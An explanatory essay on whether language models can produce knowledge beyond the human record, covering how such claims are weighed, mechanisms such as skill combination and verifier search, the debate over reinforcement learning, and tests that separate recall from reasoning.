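# Can language models solve problems beyond human knowledge, and how to tell

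## What it means to go beyond human knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text continues. Developers train these models mostly on text that people wrote, so researchers dispute whether a model can solve a problem that nobody has solved or can only return and rearrange what its training text contained. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists notable AI results in mathematics for most months of 2026. Some are minor, and others concern famous unsolved problems. "Beyond human knowledge" can mean several things that need different evidence, so anyone judging such a result needs to know which meaning is being claimed.

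### How developers train a model, and what an agent adds

To begin training a language model, the developer runs a very large body of text through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts each next token better. A token is a word or part of one, such as "un", "believ" and "able" in Liu's example. The model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and gives each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again. The training uses no text from after a certain day, called the model's cut-off date.

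Reinforcement learning comes next. The model tries tasks, and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) distinguishes scoring by people from scoring by a verifier, a program or procedure that checks whether a proposed solution is correct. A model graded by people learns to satisfy human judgement, and Cunningham argues that it will reach the limits of human expertise but rarely pass them. With a verifier, an attempt can score well even if no person would have thought of it, which is one of several ways a model might exceed its training text.

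Many of the results in dispute come from agents. Liu defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software around the model. When the model's output contains a request in a set format, such as one for a literature search, the harness runs the search, adds the results to the model's input, and lets the model continue. A harness can also supply a place to run code, files that serve as memory, and more copies of the model to divide the work. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent in which one part generates a solution, another checks it and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the attempts run out. The search tool matters a great deal when judging whether a solution is new, because an agent can find a solution on the web that was not in its training text. Ruling out the training text as a source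 therefore does not rule out copying.

### Three areas and three claims

This section distinguishes three areas. The written record, W, is everything that people have written down. Human reach, H(e), is everything that people can work out with effort e. Its boundary depends on e, since a whole field working for thirty years will work out more than one specialist can in an afternoon. Model reach, M(c), is everything that a given model or agent can solve with compute c.

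The weakest claim is that a model exceeds one expert's breadth, meaning that it solves something outside H(e) when e is one person's effort over a few days. Cunningham pictures three people, each best at a different task, and a model that equals the best of them at every task. The model outdoes each person overall but adds nothing to what the three know between them. Feng and colleagues describe current models similarly, as much shallower than a specialist in any one subject but superhuman in breadth. Their example comes from arithmetic geometry, where three mathematicians had calculated some cases of certain constants, called eigenweights, but did not know how to find them all. Aletheia found a general method using techniques from algebraic combinatorics, a field whose methods were unfamiliar to the three. The result was also new to the record, but the agent's advantage over the mathematicians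 was its knowledge of a second field, and a combinatorialist who came across the question might have done the same.

A model has to produce something outside W to exceed the written record. In August 2026 Anthropic reported such a case, concerning the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros in question lie where the hypothesis puts them. An unreleased version of the company's model Claude raised that bound to 67.2%. If no paper contained a proof of the higher figure, the model cannot have looked it up. But the proof drew on decades of earlier research, and it doesn't settle whether a few specialists would have got as far with another year.

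The strongest claim is that a model exceeds human ability, meaning that it solves something outside H(e) for any effort people could realistically make. This is hard to establish because it concerns what people could have done, and in most fields nobody can run the comparison. It is possible in chess, where engines have played above human level since the 1990s. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn what such a program has learned. They studied AlphaZero, which is not a language model and which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They extracted patterns from its internal activations and kept those that carried information missing from human games and that another program could learn. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these patterns. In one position, most players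 would continue the attack on the king's side with a rook capture, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups its pieces on the other wing. After studying such positions, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. The sample was small, but the study suggests that people can learn some of what AlphaZero had learned beyond the human record, even though they cannot match its playing strength.

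When a mathematical problem has stayed open for decades, that is some evidence that people find it hard. But Feng and colleagues think it likely that many open questions can be solved with existing techniques and remain open only because the right experts have not had time for them.

### A ladder of results

A result can also depart from the record by a smaller or larger step. Six rungs cover most cases.

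1. Recall, or retrieval: the model produces an answer, or the decisive step towards it, because it was in the training text. A model that gives Euclid's argument when someone asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes is recalling it.
2. Rediscovery: the model works out independently a result that already exists somewhere in the literature. A possible case is problem 397 on the list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, produced a proof, and the problem then turned out, as Liu recounts, to have appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team.
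3. A new result by a standard method. Liu gives Erdős problem 728, which was open but minor and yielded to known methods.
4. A new combination of methods, or recombination. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The question is geometric, and the construction came from algebraic number theory.
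5. A new method, which other people can then carry to other problems. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument showed that no list can contain every real number, and logicians later built many of their impossibility proofs on it.
6. A new question or theory, such as the idea that there are numbers below zero.

The examples on the top two rungs are human because people dispute whether any model has reached those rungs. Masley argues in *AI can obviously create new knowledge* that models create plenty of knowledge by joining existing concepts, but finds it hard to imagine one inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training text had hinted at them. Ruthenis takes a harsher view in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, arguing that models delivered a result as big as the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, before producing even a small conceptual insight, and that the result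 was still "conceptually stale". Liu, however, reports that many mathematicians think the unit-distance result is worthy of a top journal because its method is novel. That would put it close to the fifth rung, though the border between a clever combination and a new method is partly a matter of taste.

A result's importance should be rated separately from the novelty of its method, because a result can have one without the other. For example, a standard method can settle a famous question. Feng and colleagues propose a five-level scale for importance, from negligible novelty, fit for a student exercise, to a landmark on the order of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

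The rung also depends on what the system started with. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes a hypothetical "MathZero" that receives only the foundations of mathematics and has to discover the rest. Nearly everything it proved would already be known to humans, but it could not have recalled any of it. Observers can seldom rule out recall in a model trained on most of the literature, so a comparable test has to go beyond known results.

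### Weighing an observation

What the observer sees is a correct proof, and the same proof might come from recall or from new work. One way to measure what it is worth is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the model can solve new problems of this kind) ÷ P(observation, if the model only recalls)

A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way. Multiplying the odds from before the observation by the ratio gives the updated odds.

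In this example with invented numbers, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that some model can solve new problems in graph theory. The model then solves a textbook exercise. A capable model would do so 95% of the time, and a model that can only recall would do so 90% of the time, because solutions to textbook exercises are all over the web. Multiplying the reader's odds by the ratio of 0.95 to 0.90, about 1.06, raises the 20% to only 21%. High scores on exam-style tests can be weak evidence for the same reason. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) noted that the models may already have trained on the questions.

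Now suppose the model proves an open conjecture, and that a capable model would solve one such problem in ten. A model that only recalls could succeed only if somebody had already written down a solution that specialists overlooked. After a thorough literature search, the reader puts the chance of that at 0.2%. The ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.002 = 50, so odds of 1 to 4 that the model is capable become 12.5 to 1, or about 93%. After a careless search, the reader might have to put the chance of an overlooked solution at 4%. The ratio would then be 2.5, and the same proof would leave the reader at about 38%. Much of the work of checking a claim goes into making the chance of success by recall small, and into finding out whether it really is small.

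The calculation should also include failures. Suppose the one success came with fifty failures on similar, independent problems. After the thorough search, each failure has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.998, and the ratios for all 51 attempts multiply to about 0.28, which favours a model that only recalls over one that solves one problem in ten. But the same attempts favour a model that solves one in fifty over one that only recalls, by about 4 to 1. A claim that a model "can solve open problems" is therefore hard to assess without a success rate.

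### The exchange between Wyeth and Demski

In early 2025 Cole Wyeth, a researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong, argued that language models had "never done anything important". Wyeth wrote that they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and had made "precisely zero" new connections or insights in any science, despite apparently memorising more than any human could. Wyeth granted that they could solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods, but did not think they could do novel research.

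Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, thought it plausible, though not certain, that language models could solve problems beyond human knowledge, and asked other readers for examples. Demski's own example was a rumour about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work and found no solution online. A language model offered a causal explanation of the failure and suggested a modified setup, which worked. The fix seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it must be online, but could not find it even knowing the details. That second search matters most to the likelihood ratio, because it makes recall less probable. But the story is hearsay, and it includes no count of the language model suggestions that other chemists tried without success.

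Demski also had a reason to expect such cases. To predict text well, a model may have to build a picture of the world from scattered hints, and that picture could contain facts that no single text states. Demski cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model further on only the distances between an unnamed city and known ones, after which the model could identify the city as Paris. Demski conceded that the setup was artificial and that people already knew the answer. The experiment showed that a model can infer something its further training never stated, but not that it can discover something people don't know.

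Wyeth said that proving any open conjecture in mathematics would count, as long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose. Wyeth's general standard was "conceptual knowledge production". Another participant cited a mathematics paper that credited language models with an interesting conjecture and a more elegant proof of it. This changed Wyeth's view only slightly, because people seemed to have proved the result first. Wyeth had also tried models in research and found them always "almost useful". Part of the disagreement was about which rung matters. The chemist's fix, if the story is true, belongs on the third or fourth rung, whereas conceptual production suggests the fifth or sixth. Wyeth's test of proving an open conjecture was easier to meet than conceptual knowledge production, because a standard method can be enough to prove an open conjecture.

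By August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, took it as given in its note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that models make novel discoveries in many domains. The note recalled that people had remarked on the absence of such discoveries only a year earlier. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

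## How a model trained on human text could exceed it

A language model could exceed human performance, even though for most of its training it improves only by predicting human text more accurately. This training seems to impose a limit, since a perfect predictor of human text would write only as well as people do. There are at least four ways past that limit, each of which works only under certain conditions: combining skills, cancelling errors, inferring facts that no text states, and searching with a verifier.

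### Combining skills

Suppose a training text demonstrates 1,000 skills, such as completing the square, arguing by contradiction or using a metaphor. The number of different sets of five is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion.

Suppose also that the text runs to 15 trillion tokens and that every 100-token stretch uses a different set of five skills. Its 150 billion stretches would cover less than 2% of the possible sets. A model that could combine any five of these skills would mostly be using combinations absent from its training text, even though it learned each skill from that text.

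Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, worked out how learning to predict text might by itself teach a model to combine skills. They assumed that each piece of text draws on a random set of skills, so predicting it well requires using those skills together. Under their assumptions, if a model is reasonably good at single skills, scaling it up tenfold makes it about as good at pairs, and another tenfold makes it about as good at sets of four. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, tested chatbots by picking random sets of skills from a list and asking for a text that used the whole set. GPT-4 did reasonably well with sets of five. The team calculated that it was probably combining skills in ways it had not seen in training.

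The counting argument shows that a random combination is probably new, but not that it is useful. The useful combinations are also the ones people are most likely to have tried. Solving a problem usually takes a chain of skills, each applied to the result of the one before, so errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

The results of 2026 have largely removed the doubt, which was reasonable in 2023, about whether the argument carries over from writing exercises to research. The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture and Aletheia's work on eigenweights each solved a problem in one field with methods from another, as this mechanism would suggest. The mechanism is a weaker explanation for a method that doesn't consist of known parts, if models ever produce one.

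### Cancelling errors

If three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

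A model trained on many people's text can make fewer mistakes than those people make on average. Suppose 60% of chess players find the good move in some position and the rest scatter over several bad ones. A model that predicts these players well gives the good move a probability of 60%. If the program picks moves at random according to the model's probabilities, it finds the good move about as often as the players do. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the program favour the most probable move more strongly, and near zero it plays the good move almost every time.

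In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this by training small models on chess games from the website Lichess, written as text. They limited each model to games by players below a certain rating and never gave it the rules. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The team's explanation is that a low temperature acts like a vote among the players, which helps only when their mistakes differ enough to cancel. They also proved, for a simplified setting, that a model that reproduces the average of its experts cannot beat the best of them without lowering the temperature.

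The experiment is old, but it showed that a model can, in principle, outperform every person whose games it learned from, without any reward for winning. The mechanism has a strict limit, though. If the three judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right just 35.2% of the time. On an open problem, nobody has written down the right answer, so there is no majority to find. Cancelling errors may make each routine step of a long proof more reliable, but it can't supply the idea that people were missing, so it explains little of what models did in 2026.

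### Inferring what no text states

Several documents can together determine a fact that none of them states. For example, suppose a flat map has towns at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 8), and a fourth town whose location isn't given. One document puts the fourth town at a distance of 5 from the first town, and another puts it 5 from the second, so it must be at (3, 4) or (3, −4). A third document puts it 4 from the third town, which leaves only (3, 4).

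The Paris experiment that Demski cited works in the same way. It is one of five tasks in *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) in which the evidence was scattered across many training documents. The model could name the city and answer questions that depended on knowing which city it was, without seeing worked examples in its input or writing out any reasoning first. In another task, a model trained on the results of single coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. In a third, a model trained on pairs of numbers, x and f(x), could write a definition of f and compute its inverse.

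Scientific papers could contain undiscovered results of this kind, with the premises split across different journals. A literature search for an earlier solution could miss such a result, because no single paper contains it. But the evidence must be sufficient to determine the answer. Two distances on the map leave two possible places, and reasoning alone can't settle which is right, so someone has to measure a third distance. The experiments were also easier than working from real literature, because the researchers knew the answers and supplied training data that pointed to them. Agents have since made the mechanism easier to use. An agent with a search tool can put the relevant papers together in its input, so the connection no longer has to form during training.

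### Searching with a verifier

Suppose a model solves a certain problem on one try in 1,000. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent tries succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

and for 3,000 tries it is about 95%. A majority vote would throw the correct solution away, since it turns up only once or twice. A verifier picks it out. This is how a model that nearly always fails can still solve a problem, and a person has no time for thousands of serious attempts.

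The verifier has to be strict. Suppose a model solves a problem about once in 1,000 tries, and the verifier wrongly accepts one bad attempt in 1,000. Then 1,000 tries yield on average about one true solution and one false one, and somebody still has to tell them apart. A set of tests can serve as the verifier for computer programs. For mathematics, the strictest verifier is Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Many questions, such as whether a theory is illuminating, have no such check.

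Whether search works also depends on how often a try succeeds. If one try in a million succeeds, 1,000 tries have a 0.1% chance of solving the problem. Nobody knows the rate for an open problem beforehand, and it may be zero. Developers have responded partly by running more tries, as in the 10,000-agent run on the Navier–Stokes equations, and partly by having later tries build on earlier ones. Aletheia, for example, revises rejected solutions, which can succeed where thousands of fresh starts would not.

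### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

A developer can also use the verified successes to train the model, as in reinforcement learning with a verifier. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If it only improves reliability, the model needs fewer attempts but can't solve any problem it couldn't already solve with enough attempts.

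The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as above. The choice of k can change which model scores higher. In an invented example, a base model solves problem A on 20% of tries and problem B on 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A on 90% of tries and never solves B. Its average success rate on one try has risen from 10.5% to 45%. But with 256 tries, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, an average of 96%, while the trained model's average cannot exceed 50%.

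Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern when they compared real models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems in one try, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version did. In another run, success at one try on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while success within 256 tries fell. The base models also gave high probability to the trained models' solutions. The team concluded that current reinforcement learning does not produce new reasoning. Training a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions did extend the range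 of problems it could solve, but the new ability came from the stronger model. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, likewise found that after reinforcement learning, models stopped finding a verified solution to more questions than they newly solved.

One objection is that a base model given hundreds of tries may guess the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed counting a try only if its reasoning is also correct, because the base model it examined often reached right answers by flawed reasoning. This weakens the evidence from mathematics, but Yue and colleagues had read solutions by hand and found sound reasoning in at least one try for 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems that the base model solved. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess will hardly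 ever pass all the tests.

Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged reinforcement learning enables a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with very many tries. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), Tang, Cao and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model and tracked its success rate within 1,024 tries. That rate rose early in training and then levelled off, while the success rate on a single try kept climbing. They called the two phases discovery and sharpening. Both sides may therefore have been describing different stages of the same process, although the *Ring-Zero* team suspected that the early gains came from abilities dormant in the base model.

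A more direct reply is that a model may learn to combine skills it already has but has never put together. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model separate operations on strings of text, f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). With reinforcement learning, the model then learned to combine the operations and could do so in new cases. Sceptics could still say that a model trained on the web had already seen many combined operations.

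In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on an invented system of rewriting rules, so they knew everything it had seen. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" into "a" in one move. Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups within 1,024 tries. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 tries. The researchers checked every move against the rules and found that the model came to rely on valid shortcuts rather than illegal moves that happened to end on the right symbol.

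A repeat of the experiment trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logic circuits. The model learned several valid shortcuts, including one that neither the demonstrations nor the training problems required. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures that the base model does not produce within any practical number of tries. However, the procedures were compressed chains of steps the model already had, and it needed them because of the tight limit on length.

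Other experiments from 2026 support the sceptics' view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The model could already solve all 29 before that training when given 64 tries at each. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, working backwards, or both. After reinforcement learning, the models taught both methods solved at least 95% of harder puzzles, because they had learned which method suited which puzzle. Models taught only one method stalled at about 50% or 60%, and none invented the other.

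*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is harder to interpret. It reports an experiment in which a base model wrote solutions to competition problems, but the RL-trained model's choice was substituted wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% by itself. Each substitution altered everything the base model wrote after it, so a small number of changed tokens doesn't prove that the change in ability was small.

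Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers the best reconciliation so far. Qu argues that the dispute has no general answer because the effect depends on what the base model can already do, and tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Qu gave copies of a model different preparation, then put all of them through the same reinforcement learning and tested them on problems that mixed the operations. The results for one of the three models, Qwen3-1.7B, were:

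| Preparation | Success at one try, before → after | Success within 64 tries, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, never mixed | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

In the second row, the model could perform each operation perfectly, but it never found a full solution, so there was no success to reinforce. In the third row, reinforcement learning more than doubled the share of problems that the model could solve within 64 tries, which looks like added ability. In the last row, most of the gain is in reliability, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Another of the models, Gemma-3-1B, went from 0% to 47.6% at one try without any mixed examples. Before reinforcement learning began, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems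 at least once in 64 tries, and those few successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

Studies of other tasks support this. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reported true gains, of up to 42% within 128 tries, only when the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning collapses on programming problems that the base model never solves. Help from a teacher can get around this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used such help on problems near or beyond the model's limit and raised success both with one try and within 256, though part of the gain then comes from the teacher.

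As of the end of 2026, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves in practice if the model has the necessary skills and occasionally finds a full solution by chance. It mostly adds reliability on problems the model already solves often, and without help it adds nothing on problems the model never solves. Neither side's general claim therefore holds. Apart from the trillion-parameter run, these experiments used fairly small models, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed to the mathematical results of 2026.

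### Interpolation and the OMEGA benchmark

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed the ARC puzzles to test how systems handle unfamiliar tasks, has raised the more basic objection that language models interpolate. In this view, training fits a surface to known examples, and the model answers new questions with points between them. For example, joining the points of y = x² at x = 1, 2 and 3 with straight lines gives 6.5 at x = 2.5, close to the true value of 6.25. But extending the last line to x = 10 gives 44, while the true value is 100. A model of this kind would do well on problems that resemble many solved ones and fail on a problem that needs a different method, even if the wording is familiar.

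*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that can test this prediction. Some tests alter a known problem to check whether a model is recalling the answer, whereas OMEGA controls which problems a model is trained on and then varies, in three ways, how far the test problems depart from them.

- Harder versions of a known problem: a model that has practised counting rectangles in an octagon has to count them in a twelve-sided figure.
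- Combined skills: a model that has practised finding greatest common divisors and the roots of polynomials, separately, has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- New strategies: the familiar method becomes hopelessly long and the model has to find another. For example, how many words of length n can one form from three letters if each letter is available n − 1 times? Listing cases works for small n. But the limit rules out only the three words that repeat a single letter, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3, or 240 for n = 5.

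The team first gave harder and harder versions of the problems to four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Accuracy started near 100% and fell towards zero. More tries helped with moderately hard problems, but on the hardest level of one letter puzzle the models failed in all 32 tries. Calculation errors were only part of the cause. On one type of problem, DeepSeek-R1's failed solutions contained less calculation and more guessing as the problems grew, although the calculations they did contain were more often correct.

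The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time. According to Dziri (2025), a co-author, accuracy rose by an average of 38 percentage points on familiar problems and 19 on moderately harder ones. Accuracy on problems that combined two skills improved little or not at all, even where the model had mastered both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. In one case where the base model had reached 70%, training on the familiar method lowered accuracy by 30 points. These results are roughly what the interpolation view predicts.

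Later work has revised the findings on combined skills most. OMEGA's training deliberately left out combined problems. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models either on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, or on sequences of operations. Practice on single operations did little for sequences, but practice on sequences improved both. It also carried over to longer sequences than the models had practised, though accuracy fell with length. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing mathematics problems in pairs for training and tested models on chains of three. Accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. Combining is apparently a skill in its own right, and models can learn it and extend it somewhat beyond the examples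 they practised on, so OMEGA's result shows a weakness of one way of training rather than a fixed limit.

The evidence on new strategies is more mixed. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) tested 7-billion-parameter models on 100 of OMEGA's problems of this kind. The base model already solved 42, far above the near-zero scores of 2025, but there were 34 that no version solved. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), a model of similar size solved 45.4% of held-out OMEGA problems within 64 tries. But the model's reinforcement learning had included other problems from the same pools, so the strategies may no longer have been new to it.

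These models are much smaller than the systems that produced the research results of 2026, and those results are the harder test for Chollet's view. If interpolation means that a model can solve only problems that closely resemble solved ones, the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture counts heavily against it. A defender can reply that the training text covered both geometry and algebraic number theory, so a construction joining them still lies "between" known examples, but by that standard much of human mathematics is interpolation too. The view can be tested only if its supporters specify beforehand which problems are too far from the training text for a model to solve, as OMEGA did on a small scale.

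## Testing small problems for recall

Testers who know the answer to a small problem can change the problem, give it to a model hundreds of times and see which changes make the model fail. They can't do this with a famous open problem, because it is solved for the first time only once. Small problems therefore give the clearest evidence of how much models depend on recall, although they are far easier than the problems in dispute.

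### Altering a known problem

The simplest test changes a detail so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. Changing the numbers doesn't change the reasoning or the difficulty, so a model that understands the question should do about equally well with any of them. GPT-4 answered four versions 60 times each, and was right almost every time on one and wrong almost every time on another.

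The team also checked that models could handle the separate steps. They kept the same family and asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. Models answered these questions reliably whatever the numbers, so neither the arithmetic nor the family relations explained their failures on the original question. Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did much better on that question, but their accuracy still varied widely between versions of it.

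A model that gets every version right may have learned the template, even though it isn't repeating one stored answer. When the team trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Alice problems, it went from solving none to doing well across the versions. They suspect that something similar happened to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it did better on versions that were public before its release than on later ones. An altered problem therefore works as a test only until models have trained on problems like it.

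In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made literal versions of 30 riddles by removing the trick. In one riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket. The solution is that the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the literal version, only five people take an egg, so the sixth egg is left over. Nine models answered every question ten times. They averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the literal versions, and in about nine out of ten errors on the literal versions, the model had looked for a trick. A hundred people, who answered six questions each, did better on the literal versions, scoring 80.5% on them and 50.5% on the riddles.

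To test for recall directly, the team gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked for the rest word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle's wording, the more often it solved the riddle and the more often it got the literal version wrong. This is the most convincing result in the study, because greater general ability should improve scores on both versions.

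These are averages, though, and the models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 got 34.6% of the literal versions right, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had memorised just as many riddles, got 86.0%, more than the human participants. Memorising a riddle evidently doesn't prevent a model from answering the changed version correctly. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, and many of the literal questions still ended by asking how this was possible, which hints at a trick. The comparison with humans is also uneven, because the team discarded answers from participants who already knew a riddle. The human score on the riddles therefore measures solving, while the models' score mixes solving with recall.

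Another way to alter a problem is to keep its structure but replace the names. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival theories, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the ether, and asked which theory in each pair reinterpreted the facts. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% with the names replaced, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy also fell, from 83% to 25%, on the two of the five cases that the researchers had made up. The model could hardly have remembered those, so the names must also have helped in some way other than recall, probably by carrying meaning.

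Relativity was the exception, and the model recognized it every time, even in disguise, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) identifies the theory whatever symbols are used. Success on a disguised problem is therefore weak evidence against recall if the problem still contains a formula or distinctive number that identifies it.

### Generating problems at random

Altering problems by hand is slow, and a handmade variant may still resemble something in the training text. A program can generate as many new problems as a tester wants, along with their answers. *Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on finite automata, which are among the simplest models of a computer. A finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each letter determines its next state, and it accepts the string if it finishes in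 a state designated as accepting. For example, a two-state automaton can accept exactly the strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's by switching state at each a and staying in the same state at each b.

The models had to write out the full table for an automaton that accepts a given set of strings and no others. GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-fast all solved a textbook problem in which the set was the strings whose third letter from the end is an a. They were then asked directly for the table for the strings whose fourth letter from the end is an a and in which bb never comes before an a, and all three failed.

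The variant is much harder than the textbook problem, though the two look similar. An automaton for the textbook problem has to remember the last three letters, each of them a or b, which takes 2³ = 8 states. The smallest complete automaton for the variant has 17 states, so its transition table has 34 entries instead of 16. The models may have failed on the variant because they had memorised the textbook answer, or because they make more mistakes in a longer table.

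The full experiment had 90 published problems and 180 new ones, of which the team wrote 60 by hand and generated 120. For a generated problem, a program drew a random automaton and turned it into an expression for the strings it accepts, using a result called Arden's theorem. If a set of strings R satisfies

R = Q + RP,

and P does not contain the empty string, then R = QP*. Here the plus sign means "or", and P* means any number of repetitions of P, including none. Suppose that R = a + Rb. Every string in R is then either a, or a string in R followed by b, so R consists of a, ab, abb and so on, which is ab*. Repeating this for each state gives a long nested expression that no textbook is likely to contain. The results were:

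| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Grok-4.1-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published problems | 84.2% | 85.0% | 89.5% |
| New problems, prompted directly | 20.7% | 29.3% | 59.1% |

A tester can turn such a drop into a rough estimate of recall. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share r of the published problems and solves the others at a rate s. Its score on the published problems is then r + (1 − r)s, and its score on new problems of equal difficulty is s. It follows that

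r = (published score − new score) ÷ (1 − new score).

For Grok, the formula gives (0.895 − 0.591) ÷ 0.409 ≈ 0.74, as if the model had recalled about three-quarters of the published problems. A model that scores 90% on old problems and 80% on new ones would have recalled half of the old ones, so even a small drop in score can indicate a lot of recall. But the formula works only if the old and new problems are equally hard, and Shelat and colleagues graded 41% of the new ones as hard, so Grok's true share could be much lower than three-quarters.

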